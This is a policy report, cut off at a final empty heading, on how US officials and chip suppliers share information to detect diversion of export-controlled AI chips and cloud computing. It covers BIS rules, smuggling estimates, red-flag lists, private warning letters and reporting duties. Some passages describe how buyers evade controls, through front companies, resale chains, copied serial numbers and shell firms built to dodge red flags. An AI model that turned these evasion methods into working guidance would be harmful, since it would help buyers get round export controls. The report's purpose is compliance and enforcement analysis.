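# Information Sharing Between Governments and Suppliers to Detect Diversion of AI Chips and Cloud Computing

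## Controlled AI chips, diversion, and who sees what

The United States requires a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to companies from China and certain other countries. Buyers evade this requirement on a large scale by using front companies, resellers and rented data centres. To catch them, government officials warn the firms that make, sell and rent out the chips about suspect buyers, and the firms report orders and customers to officials. US agencies are central to this work because US law applies to most of these chips wherever they are, though many of the known schemes run through Southeast Asia.

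### Which chips, and for whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It identifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (the basic step of AI arithmetic) times the bit length of the operation. The thresholds include TPP values of 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. Nvidia's widely used H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review (2026), and the newer B200 has about 36,000. Regulators can also add up the TPP of the chips in a data centre to measure the whole facility. Servers that contain a controlled chip fall under the same rules, even if the official list puts them under another heading, as BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding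 Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). The term "controlled AI chips" covers both the chips and these servers.

A seller may need a licence because of where the chips are going or because of who is getting them. The destinations that require one include China and, since 19 November 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain US-related or preapproved parties, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The company test covers any firm that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. Such a firm is a restricted-country company wherever it operates, so selling to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group requires a licence just as selling to the group does.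 BIS dates this requirement to November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

BIS grants some export licences. Since January 2026, it has reviewed applications to send certain chips to China and Macau case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A controlled chip in a Chinese data centre is therefore not evidence of a crime unless a check shows that no licence covers it.

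### Forms of diversion

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips, or of access to their computing power, to a user or use that the rules forbid, whoever the declared buyer is. The simplest form involves a false end user, a front company that orders servers for what it says is its own data centre and then ships them onward. US prosecutors allege this in the largest case so far, which involves over $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer Super Micro. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes their claim that the buyer had no capacity to store or use such quantities.

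In other schemes, the first buyer may be genuine but sells the chips to a dealer in a third country, who sells them to another dealer, and so on until they reach China, where trading them doesn't break local law.

Chips can also reach their declared destination and then leave, either before an inspection or after passing one. In 2025 testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited reporting that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the Super Micro indictment describes a similar trick with non-working replicas.

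With remote access, a company from a restricted country rents time on chips in someone else's data centre, so no hardware moves. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The agency did not make large-scale remote access a ground for requiring a licence in its own right until November 2026, when it also contended that a 2023 rule had always covered data centres whose main user was a restricted-country company.

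### How much gets through

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, but Epoch AI estimated in April 2026, with 90% confidence, that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there in 2024 and 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Many smuggled chips are faster than an H100, so the number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, with a range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The estimate does not include remote access to chips.

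A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at both points. For the exit, it compiled allegations from indictments and investigative journalism covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false or overstated claims and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled the result up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For sales in China, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each one handles (204 to 12,000 chips a year in most periods) and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave 700,000. The dealer method comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which had estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain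 inputs and blended the results, giving more weight to the exit estimate.

The range is wide mainly because the share of diversion that investigators and journalists detect is uncertain. If they detect 10%, the true total is ten times what they have seen, but if they detect 80%, it is only a quarter more. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, with a range of 10 to 80% in its main text and 10 to 60% in a note. It bases these figures largely on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because no one has measured the rate for chips. Better information sharing ought to raise the detection rate, but this is also the quantity with the least evidence behind it. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. The two methods roughly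 agree, which is only limited reassurance because both rely heavily on press investigations from the same two years.

### The path of one server

When an eight-chip server ends up in a Malaysian data centre, Nvidia has designed the chips and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, has made them. The foundry holds the design file and its own production records, from which it can estimate how many transistors each chip has, but it doesn't know who the end customer is. The foundry's own evasion risk comes from designers who hide a Chinese parent company and order their own chips, which BIS addressed in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Even for these orders, the foundry may see only part of the product, because BIS does not expect it to count transistors on pieces of the package that another firm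 makes.

Nvidia knows who buys from it directly, but what it knows about later sales depends on the sales channel. Avellar and Grunewald describe several channels. Some end customers buy directly from the chip designer, some from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and some through distributors. The few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with end customers. They sell through small resellers scattered around the world, whose sales don't appear in the designer's records.

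The chip designer can still send inspectors. Nvidia did so when a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection. Epoch AI nonetheless lists 2,400 chips under William's name as allegedly smuggled.

The server maker has the serial numbers, the configuration, the price and the delivery address, and it hears from the customer again if the customer wants installation or repairs. If the buyer is a reseller, the server maker may never get those later requests. Freight forwarders and carriers hold waybills and tracking data, which show where a crate went but not what the recipient did with it.

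Once the server is running, the data centre operator has the best view of it. Operators already log chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But each operator sees only its own customers, so a tenant can spread its work over several providers without any of them seeing the total. An inspector would most want inventory logs, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not cover them. BIS did require such logs from a class of preapproved data centres, but it abolished that class in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

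The tenant knows what it is computing and for whom. If it is a front company or passes its capacity on to someone else, the operator still sees a paying customer.

### Knowledge and red flags

What a firm sees can affect its legal duties, because many of them depend on its "knowledge". Under the definition that BIS applies in the US export rules, a firm has knowledge of a fact if it is sure of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, notes that the standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and matches one in the US law against bribing foreign officials.

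In BIS guidance for exporters, a "red flag" is an abnormal circumstance in a transaction that suggests the goods may be headed for an inappropriate use, user or destination. Examples include a customer with little or no business background, a freight forwarder as the final destination, and a buyer who declines routine installation. Another is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, the public US list of parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. A seller that meets a red flag must inquire. If the answers explain it, the sale may go ahead. Otherwise, BIS tells the seller to drop the transaction or submit the facts to the agency and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge of the violation.

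If there is no red flag and no specific rule says otherwise, a seller may take the customer's word. It has no general duty to investigate, but it may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales force to steer customers away from the subject of end use. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had knowledge that it intended to divert them, although the reseller itself remains liable even if it is foreign. Incriminating information that the government holds but does not share with the seller therefore gives the seller no reason to stop a sale.

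### What governments hold

Several agencies have a view of the same trade, and each has its own blind spot.

| Body | Information it holds | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licence applications, export filings, firms' disclosures, results of end-use checks (visits to confirm that goods are where, and used as, declared) | Resales between foreign firms; where chips are today |
| Census Bureau and US customs | Export filings; customs can also examine cargo | Events after the goods reach a lawful first destination |
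| Justice Department and FBI | Messages, bank records and witnesses in open cases | Schemes that have not yet drawn an investigation |
| Treasury | Banks' reports of suspicious payments | What the goods were and who ended up using them |
| Intelligence agencies | Secretly collected information on foreign buyers and networks | The order books and customer files of suppliers |
| Partner governments | Import records, company registers, access to buildings on their territory | The original sale and what the buyer told the seller |

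The routine US record is the export filing. The exporter or its freight forwarder submits shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs can all read them. Filings cover only goods that leave the United States, so a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia generates none. Licence applications for AI chips contain more information, since the applicant must attach the purchase order and state the total TPP, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Neither filings nor applications include a current inventory. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has the authority to check shipping papers against these records, but that it is unclear how systematically it does so. They describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated.

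Other bodies are involved at specific points. In November 2023, BIS and Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, announced a key term that banks can use to mark reports of suspected export-control evasion, according to Abdelhady of the law firm MassPoint. The CIA has a non-voting seat on the Operating Committee, an interagency body for licence decisions, according to BIS's published definition. Partner governments can demand records that US officials cannot easily obtain. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

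Information can also stay within government for a long time. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the alleged front company well before the indictment made the allegations public.

Suppose a server maker receives a large order from a six-month-old Malaysian company that declines installation. The server maker asks why, gets a plausible answer about an in-house engineering team, and has no other evidence to check it against. Officials in Washington have a bank's report of payments to the company from Shenzhen and a note linking its director to an earlier scheme, but they have never seen the order. Neither the server maker nor the government has enough information to stop the sale, but combining their records might show whether the chips are likely to be diverted.

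## How governments warn chip suppliers about suspect buyers

BIS has several ways to pass what US officials know to the server maker in that example. BIS (2024) described them in guidance to industry in July 2024. They range from public advice on how to recognise a suspicious buyer to a private letter requiring one firm to get a licence before it sells to a particular customer. To compare them, suppose the invented Malaysian company orders 64 eight-chip B200 servers, or 512 chips, in early 2026. At that time a seller needed no licence to ship to Malaysia unless the buyer was a restricted-country company.

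### Public red flags

BIS publishes its general red flags in the export regulations. It added eight in a December 2024 rule, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises. As with the existing red flags, a supplier that notices one must inquire before shipping.

In May 2025, BIS published red flags written specifically for AI chips. That month, it also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. The Commerce Department said it would strengthen controls through guidance instead, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The flags therefore partly replaced the licences BIS had planned to require. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated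 Circuits* (2025) lists eleven flags, four of which apply to the invented order.

| | Red flag | The invented order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer never received controlled AI chips before October 2022 | Raised: the company is six months old |
| 2 | The customer received some before October 2022 and far more afterwards | Not raised |
| 3 | The address is residential, the customer gives no other place of use, and the quantity is too large for personal use | Not raised |
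| 4 | The company has little or no presence online, or its English and non-English websites differ suspiciously | Raised: it has a one-page website |
| 5 | The installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot tell where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Raised: a Singapore holding company owns it, and the company won't name the owner |
| 6 | The consignee is a freight forwarder, bank, mail centre or similar business with no need for many AI chips | Not raised |
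| 7 | The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US screening list | Not raised |
| 8 | The end user has no premises of its own, only a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Not raised: it has leased a hall |
| 9 | The purchaser's address is in one of certain country groups for which AI chips already need a licence | Not raised: Malaysia is not in those groups |
| 10 | The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | Not raised: the landlord confirms all three |
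| 11 | A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China | Raised: it won't say who will rent the chips |

BIS also lists seven checks that sellers should make on new customers and cloud providers. The seller should check whether the customer was incorporated before or after October 2022 and trace its ownership to the ultimate parent. It should ask whether the order fits the customer's business, and tell the customer in advance which onward sales would need a licence. It should obtain a certificate that names every party and the intended use. The data centre should attest in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS regards a site visit or an independent audit as good practice. The seller should also find out whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. BIS wants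 extra scrutiny of sites that large because they could be used to train AI models for Chinese companies.

Suppose the Malaysian company answers every question and signs the certificate. It says that a Malaysian citizen owns the holding company and that local start-ups will rent the chips. The server maker has no evidence to the contrary, so it may ship.

Publishing the flags also shows evaders what to avoid. A smuggler can buy a shell company registered before October 2022, commission a better website and sign whatever the seller sends. But some flags are much harder to avoid than others. A front company that obtained the power, cooling and floor space for hundreds of servers would have built most of a real data centre. Prosecutors say the alleged front in the Super Micro case had no such facilities. Flag 11 is easy to avoid because a buyer can lie about its tenants.

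A bigger problem may be that honest buyers trigger so many of the list's flags. Flag 1 covers customers who bought no AI chips before October 2022, and flag 2 covers those who did and then bought many more. Together they describe most companies that have built AI data centres since. A seller that sees the same flag on nearly every order learns little from it and may come to treat the inquiry as paperwork.

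BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, but its summary does not mention withdrawing the 2025 flags, so they presumably still stand. The rule did change the licence requirement behind flag 11. In 2025, BIS warned that a sale to a cloud provider might need a licence if the seller knew that the provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Since 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP, whatever they use it for, with an exception for commercial recommender systems such as those of online retailers.

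That is about 330 B200s. The hypothetical order totals roughly 18 million TPP, but its servers would draw only about 1 megawatt. A seller that scrutinized only orders of 10 megawatts or more would therefore miss a sale that could breach the new limit.

### Public lists, and the year without additions

Besides describing red flags in buyers' behaviour, BIS publishes screening lists that name particular parties, including the Entity List, the Unverified List, the Military End-User List and the Denied Persons List. Each list has its own restrictions, which apply to anyone involved in a transaction under US export rules. A seller that ships to a company on the Entity List without the required licence therefore violates those rules. Six of the seven US export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 arose from the Entity List (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their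 Slowest Pace Since 2008*, Center for Strategic and International Studies).

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, according to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The public sees only a name, an address and a sentence or two of reasons, partly because the evidence may be secret.

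In the invented case, the server maker searches the lists but doesn't find the Malaysian company, which is too new to have been listed. Its director's previous company might be listed, but the new one is a separate legal entity. Real evaders exploit this. Koren and Spicher describe Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain US electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time.

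BIS has tried two ways to stop listed companies from avoiding restrictions by using new names. In October 2025 it listed three Hong Kong addresses that it associated with a procurement network for Iran, so that sales of many goods to any company at those addresses need a licence. It also issued the "affiliates rule" in September 2025, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Listed parties' stakes are added together, so stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies would be enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. Koren and Spicher estimate that the rule covers about 20,000 additional companies in China alone.

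China retaliated, and after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) scheduled its return for a year later. The day before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, when the US–China trade truce expires. For now, a legally separate subsidiary that BIS has not listed is not covered by its parent's listing. This matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese groups wherever they are. The suspension still leaves a gap for listed companies based elsewhere, such as in Singapore, which can set up subsidiaries under new names.

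BIS also stopped adding names altogether for about thirteen and a half months. According to the Federal Register, the last additions before the pause took effect on 8 October 2025. BIS filed the next ones 411 days later, on 23 November 2026, as The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reported. Other accounts give different lengths, mostly because they appeared during the pause. Koren and Spicher counted eight months in June 2026, and a former official told CBS News in November that a year had passed. Between 2018 and 2024, BIS made additions every 35 days on average, so at that pace it would have issued roughly a dozen rounds during the pause.

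The pause applied only to additions, and in November 2025 BIS removed Arrow China Electronics Trading, which it had listed a month earlier over components found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. Arnold & Porter, which represented the company, reports in *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (2025) that the committee reviewed further information and decided that the company posed no significant risk. A mistaken public warning harms the company it names, which gives officials one reason to prefer a less public method.

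The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the committee had approved more than 100 companies for listing in 2025, but the listings never appeared. Reuters' sources said the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. One of them said officials had also identified dozens of Chinese companies as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and had not listed those either. Another said listing obscure companies matters most, since suppliers may not know what they do. BIS replied that it uses many tools every day, but did not explain the pause in listings. It may have sent private letters about some of these companies, but outsiders cannot check.

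The pause ended when the US blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, which US authorities had been investigating since 2024. BIS will now review licence applications for all seven with a presumption of denial, which is stricter than a country-wide licence requirement. Because the blacklisting was public, unlike a private letter, it also led Malaysia's trade ministry to say it would advise every data centre operator in the country not to provide the seven with infrastructure, space or services, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

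### Supplier lists, Project Guardian and red-flag letters

BIS can also warn firms privately, and its July 2024 guidance describes several kinds of letter and request. A "supplier list" letter names foreign parties that have sent goods to destinations or users of concern but are not on any public list. BIS may send it to a firm that has never dealt with any of them. The recipient must check its dealings with the named parties for red flags and resolve any it finds. BIS began sending these letters in March 2024, naming nearly 700 foreign suppliers that had been passing sensitive goods to Russia. It did not publish the names, and a spokesperson declined to explain why, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks*. BIS instead pointed exporters to a public database from the British-based Open-Source Centre that contains many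 of the same companies.

BIS compiled that list from commercial trade data on past shipments. The invented Malaysian company hasn't shipped anything yet, so such a letter would probably not name it.

BIS can use a Project Guardian request to deal with a buyer's first order. It asks a firm to look out for a specific party, or for inquiries about a specific item, and to respond by refusing the order, or at least suspending it, and calling the local export enforcement office. Suppose officials take the note about the director's earlier scheme and send the server maker the names of his companies. The server maker recognises the order, holds the servers and calls. Officials then learn that the order exists, and the server maker learns that its customer is a concern. Cooperation can also reduce the penalty in a later case against the firm.

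BIS sends a firm a "red-flag" letter to warn that one of its customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item the firm previously sold it. In the invented case, BIS could send one only after the first 64 servers had been diverted and the buyer had tried to buy more, so the letter would stop only the second shipment.

This limit also affects who can receive a red-flag letter. If the server maker refuses the second order, the Malaysian company can go to a rival that has never sold to it. Under BIS's definition, the rival does not qualify for a red-flag letter, so BIS would have to reach it with a supplier list or a Project Guardian request, or list the Malaysian company publicly.

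### What a warning does to the firm that receives it

BIS treats a Project Guardian request or a red-flag letter as notice of a red flag, which it equates with knowledge of a high probability that a violation may occur. The warning therefore helps a firm avoid a bad sale, but also makes it liable if it goes ahead. Once the letter arrives, the server maker can no longer rely on the Malaysian company's story about local start-ups, which it may have accepted before. If BIS has told a firm that a party has probably diverted goods, the firm should find "affirmative information" that the party has stopped before exporting to it again. The firm should also record what it learned, how it checked it and why it decided to proceed. If it can't resolve the matter, it must refuse the sale or apply for a licence.

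If a firm ignores a warning and proceeds without a licence, BIS can treat this as an aggravating factor in any later penalty, especially if BIS itself gave the warning. A warning tells an honest firm something it could not have found out by itself, and it means that a firm that preferred not to look too closely can no longer claim ignorance.

The supplier list is less clear. In the guidance's table of duties, BIS classes it as the identification of parties of concern, without mentioning knowledge. But in the passage on affirmative information, BIS gives the example of a list of parties "known to have likely reexported items" illegally, which might describe the Russia list well. A cautious lawyer would treat both kinds of letter alike.

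The burden on the seller can also harm customers. Dropping a customer is easier than proving that it has stopped doing something, so a letter based on a weak suspicion may end a legitimate business relationship. A company on the Entity List can apply for removal, as Arrow China did with its lawyers' help, but the guidance describes no way for a company named in a private letter to find out about the letter or contest it.

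BIS can also put companies on notice publicly. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) reports that, on the day BIS issued the AI chip red flags, it also announced a "high probability" that certain advanced chips made in China had needed a US licence during design and production. It addressed the notice to all persons and companies in the United States and abroad, which makes it hard for a data centre that uses those chips to claim ignorance. Public notice works for a product that everyone can identify, but it would alert a front company that officials are still watching.

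### Letters that impose a licence, and the firms that get none

BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to tell one firm that specified items, destinations, customers or activities now need a licence, how it will review applications and how to apply. Shipping without the licence is a violation that carries administrative or criminal penalties. For the invented order, the server maker would apply for a licence instead of having to work out whether the Malaysian company was genuine, and BIS would decide with the bank report and the note about the director in its files. The November 2026 rule extends this power to data centres, so BIS can notify a seller that particular items risk ending up in a facility that serves restricted-country companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

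The letter binds only the firm that receives it, and its competitors may never hear of it. Events in 2026 showed why this can matter. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply controlled AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. In January 2025, BIS moved that requirement for some of the chips into a part of the regulations that the AI Diffusion Rule was rewriting. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but it did not formally rescind the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) says this caused industry-wide confusion about what still applied. Some firms may have concluded that they could sell to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence.

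On 31 May 2026, BIS said in published guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along. Until further notice, genuine data centre operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had. BIS also pointed firms to its procedure for disclosing their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig read as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

Nvidia said nothing had changed for it. According to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a company official told Reuters that Nvidia could not have shipped the chips because the Commerce Department had clearly imposed a licence requirement on it by letter. Other sellers had only the public rules to guide them. An anonymous paper that circulated in Washington that week claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened", and one industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips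 had gone to such subsidiaries.

That estimate comes from a single unnamed person, and Reuters called the number unclear. It could still be consistent with Nvidia's statement, because server makers and distributors also sell Nvidia's chips, and a letter to Nvidia would not by itself have bound them. If large numbers of chips did get through, those firms and AMD's sales of its own chips are the most likely routes.

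BIS can send the same private letter to every relevant seller, and it did send its supplier lists to a number of companies. A letter also takes effect without a published rule, does not alert the suspect, and spares a company from public accusation on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. These are good reasons for secrecy about one Malaysian buyer, but they don't apply to a requirement that covers every Chinese subsidiary in the world. BIS could have explained that requirement to everyone in May 2025 as easily as it did a year later. By BIS's own reading, the same law bound Nvidia and its competitors throughout, but the competitors had no clear statement of it, and a firm that misread the rules in good faith may now have violations to disclose.

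The November 2026 rule reduces the need for such letters in the countries where the known schemes have been concentrated. A server maker that received the hypothetical order today would need a licence simply because the servers are going to Malaysia, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the United States and the parties met reporting conditions. BIS would then see the order without having to warn anyone. The seller would still have to ask whether the data centre's own customers include companies from restricted countries, and a refusal to answer would be a red flag, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. For buyers with US headquarters, and in countries where AI chips still need no licence, officials hear about a suspicious order only if the seller recognises and reports it.

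## How suppliers report orders and sales to governments

A seller that refuses a suspicious order does not have to tell the government about it. The reports that suppliers must send to BIS mostly concern sales they have made, and their voluntary reports are often replies to questions from BIS or admissions of their own mistakes. These reports differ in who starts the exchange and in whether officials can learn anything before the chips leave.

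### Five kinds of report

The invented Malaysian order for 64 B200 servers could produce any of five.

| Kind | In the invented case | Compulsory? | What officials can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-order report | The server maker distrusts the buyer, refuses the order and calls BIS unprompted | No | That a buyer they may never have heard of is trying to get chips |
| Answer to a Project Guardian request | BIS has already named the director, and the server maker calls when his company places the order | No, though the request puts the firm on notice of a red flag | That a party they already suspect has approached this seller |
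| Records demand | BIS wants the purchase order, end-use statement and shipping papers | Yes | What the papers contain about a sale they have chosen to examine |
| Self-disclosure | The server maker ships, discovers that the holding company has a parent in Beijing, and admits the violation | No | How the chips got out, once they have gone |
| Transaction report | The server maker files the details of every sale in some category | Yes | The pattern of sales, with no opinion about any of them |

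A suspicious-order report is the most useful of these for catching a new front company, because it can reach officials before the servers ship. A Project Guardian request can also turn up unknown buyers if BIS asks about an item instead of a party. That works for a component that few people order. But smugglers and legitimate data centres want the same handful of AI chips, so a request to report inquiries about the B200 would cover much of a server maker's business.

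The November 2026 rule expands what BIS can demand. Holland & Knight explains that an exporter selling to a foreign data centre must now obtain information on how the data centre checks its own customers, and be able to hand it over. BIS doesn't receive this information automatically, so its staff still have to decide which sales to ask about.

### Refusing without reporting

A firm that drops an order because it cannot resolve a red flag has met its obligation. BIS's 2024 guidance attaches no penalty to refusing an order without reporting it, and even in a Project Guardian request, BIS only asks the firm to call. The compulsory reports that apply to AI chips cover sales that went ahead.

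US antiboycott rules, which BIS enforces, require American companies to report certain requests to take part in foreign boycotts, even if they refuse. No similar rule requires companies to report attempts to buy chips under a false name.

Licence applications do not fill this gap. The 64 servers now need a licence, so BIS will see the order if the seller applies. But a seller that already distrusts the buyer is more likely to drop the order than to spend weeks on an application it expects BIS to reject. BIS therefore has no record of the orders that sellers dropped because they did not believe the buyer. The buyer can use what it learned from the refusal to prepare better answers and try another server maker, which has no way of knowing about the first attempt.

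### What foundries must report

One group of suppliers, the foundries, must put their doubts about customers in writing. BIS imposed this duty in January 2025 because some chip designers hide a Chinese parent company and order their own chips.

BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the controlled performance level. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have a separate packaging company build it into something more powerful. Foundries would have struggled to notice, because their contracts could forbid them to analyse a customer's confidential design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway. BIS chose to rely on the manufacturing process and the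 transistor count, which are easier to verify. The foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packaging company.

Since 31 January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any logic chip they make on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled data-centre chip. They must follow the licence rules for such chips unless they can overcome the presumption, and how they may do so depends on who designed the chip.

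BIS and other agencies vet "approved" chip designers themselves. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and a foundry may accept their word about what a chip can do. "Authorised" designers are companies that the government has not yet vetted. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States, and no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The foundry vets these designers, who must agree to give it information that it passes to BIS. For a designer in neither group, the January 2025 rule let the foundry rely on an attestation that the chip was too small to matter, either its own or one from a packaging company that BIS had approved.

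Foundries report on authorised designers every quarter. Each report contains the designer's name, address and contact person, and the product names, model numbers (if known) and quantities of the controlled chips sold. Foundries have a month after each quarter ends to file, so they need not report a chip sold on 1 February until 31 May.

The foundry also attaches a vetting form that BIS publishes in the export regulations, with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some concern the customer's credibility, such as whether its website is hosted in a different region from its address or its emails come from outside its own domain. Others concern the deal or the customer's connections, such as whether the customer is paying more than the market price, whether money is coming from a country with no part in the transaction, and whether the customer's senior managers overlap with those of a listed company. Every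 "yes" is a red flag, and the foundry must write beside it how it resolved the concern.

This makes the form more useful than a bare sales record. If the form shows that a designer's payments came from a third country and that the foundry accepted "group treasury function" as the explanation, an official can check whether the group exists. But foundries only report to BIS when they make a sale. If the foundry disbelieves the explanation and turns the designer away, it has nothing to report about that designer for the quarter.

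BIS put the duty on foundries because very few companies can make such chips, while many design or package them. It exempted approved designers, so the quarterly reports don't cover Nvidia's or AMD's chips. The reports might reveal a shell company posing as a chip designer, but not a reseller in Malaysia sending Nvidia servers to China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group for US chipmakers, objected to the presumption soon after it took effect. In *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025), it asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. It also asked for exemptions for a foundry's own test chips and for "multi-project wafers", on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes, typically a few hundred chips per design. These requests seem reasonable, since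 a few hundred small prototypes are not enough to build an AI data centre. SIA did not object to the quarterly reports themselves in any of its seven comments on the foundry provisions.

SIA also objected that when a foundry relied on an approved packaging company, that company had to attest to the finished product's transistor count before the foundry shipped it the wafer. The packaging company hadn't received the chips yet, so it could only describe the planned design. SIA wanted BIS to drop the attestation for that shipment. An official worried about evasion might instead see a reason to tighten the rule, because a dishonest designer would supply a false plan.

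The November 2026 rule removes two of the ways round the presumption for designers that are located in riskier countries or have their ultimate parent there. According to National Law Review (2026), the riskier countries are those that already needed licences for AI chips, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers must now generally be approved or authorised. Foundries also need a licence, whatever the destination, to deliver certain advanced chips ordered by a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised because of where Israel falls in the US country groups, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without approval.

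The quarterly reports will apparently continue, since BIS kept the authorised category they belong to, but they may soon cover fewer companies. An April 2026 rule (BIS, 2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which an applicant can count as authorised for only 180 days. Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry stops reporting on it. BIS will then rely more on its initial vetting of the designer, although it has reserved the right to require reports on approved companies that raise concerns.

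### Monthly reports on sales to American companies abroad

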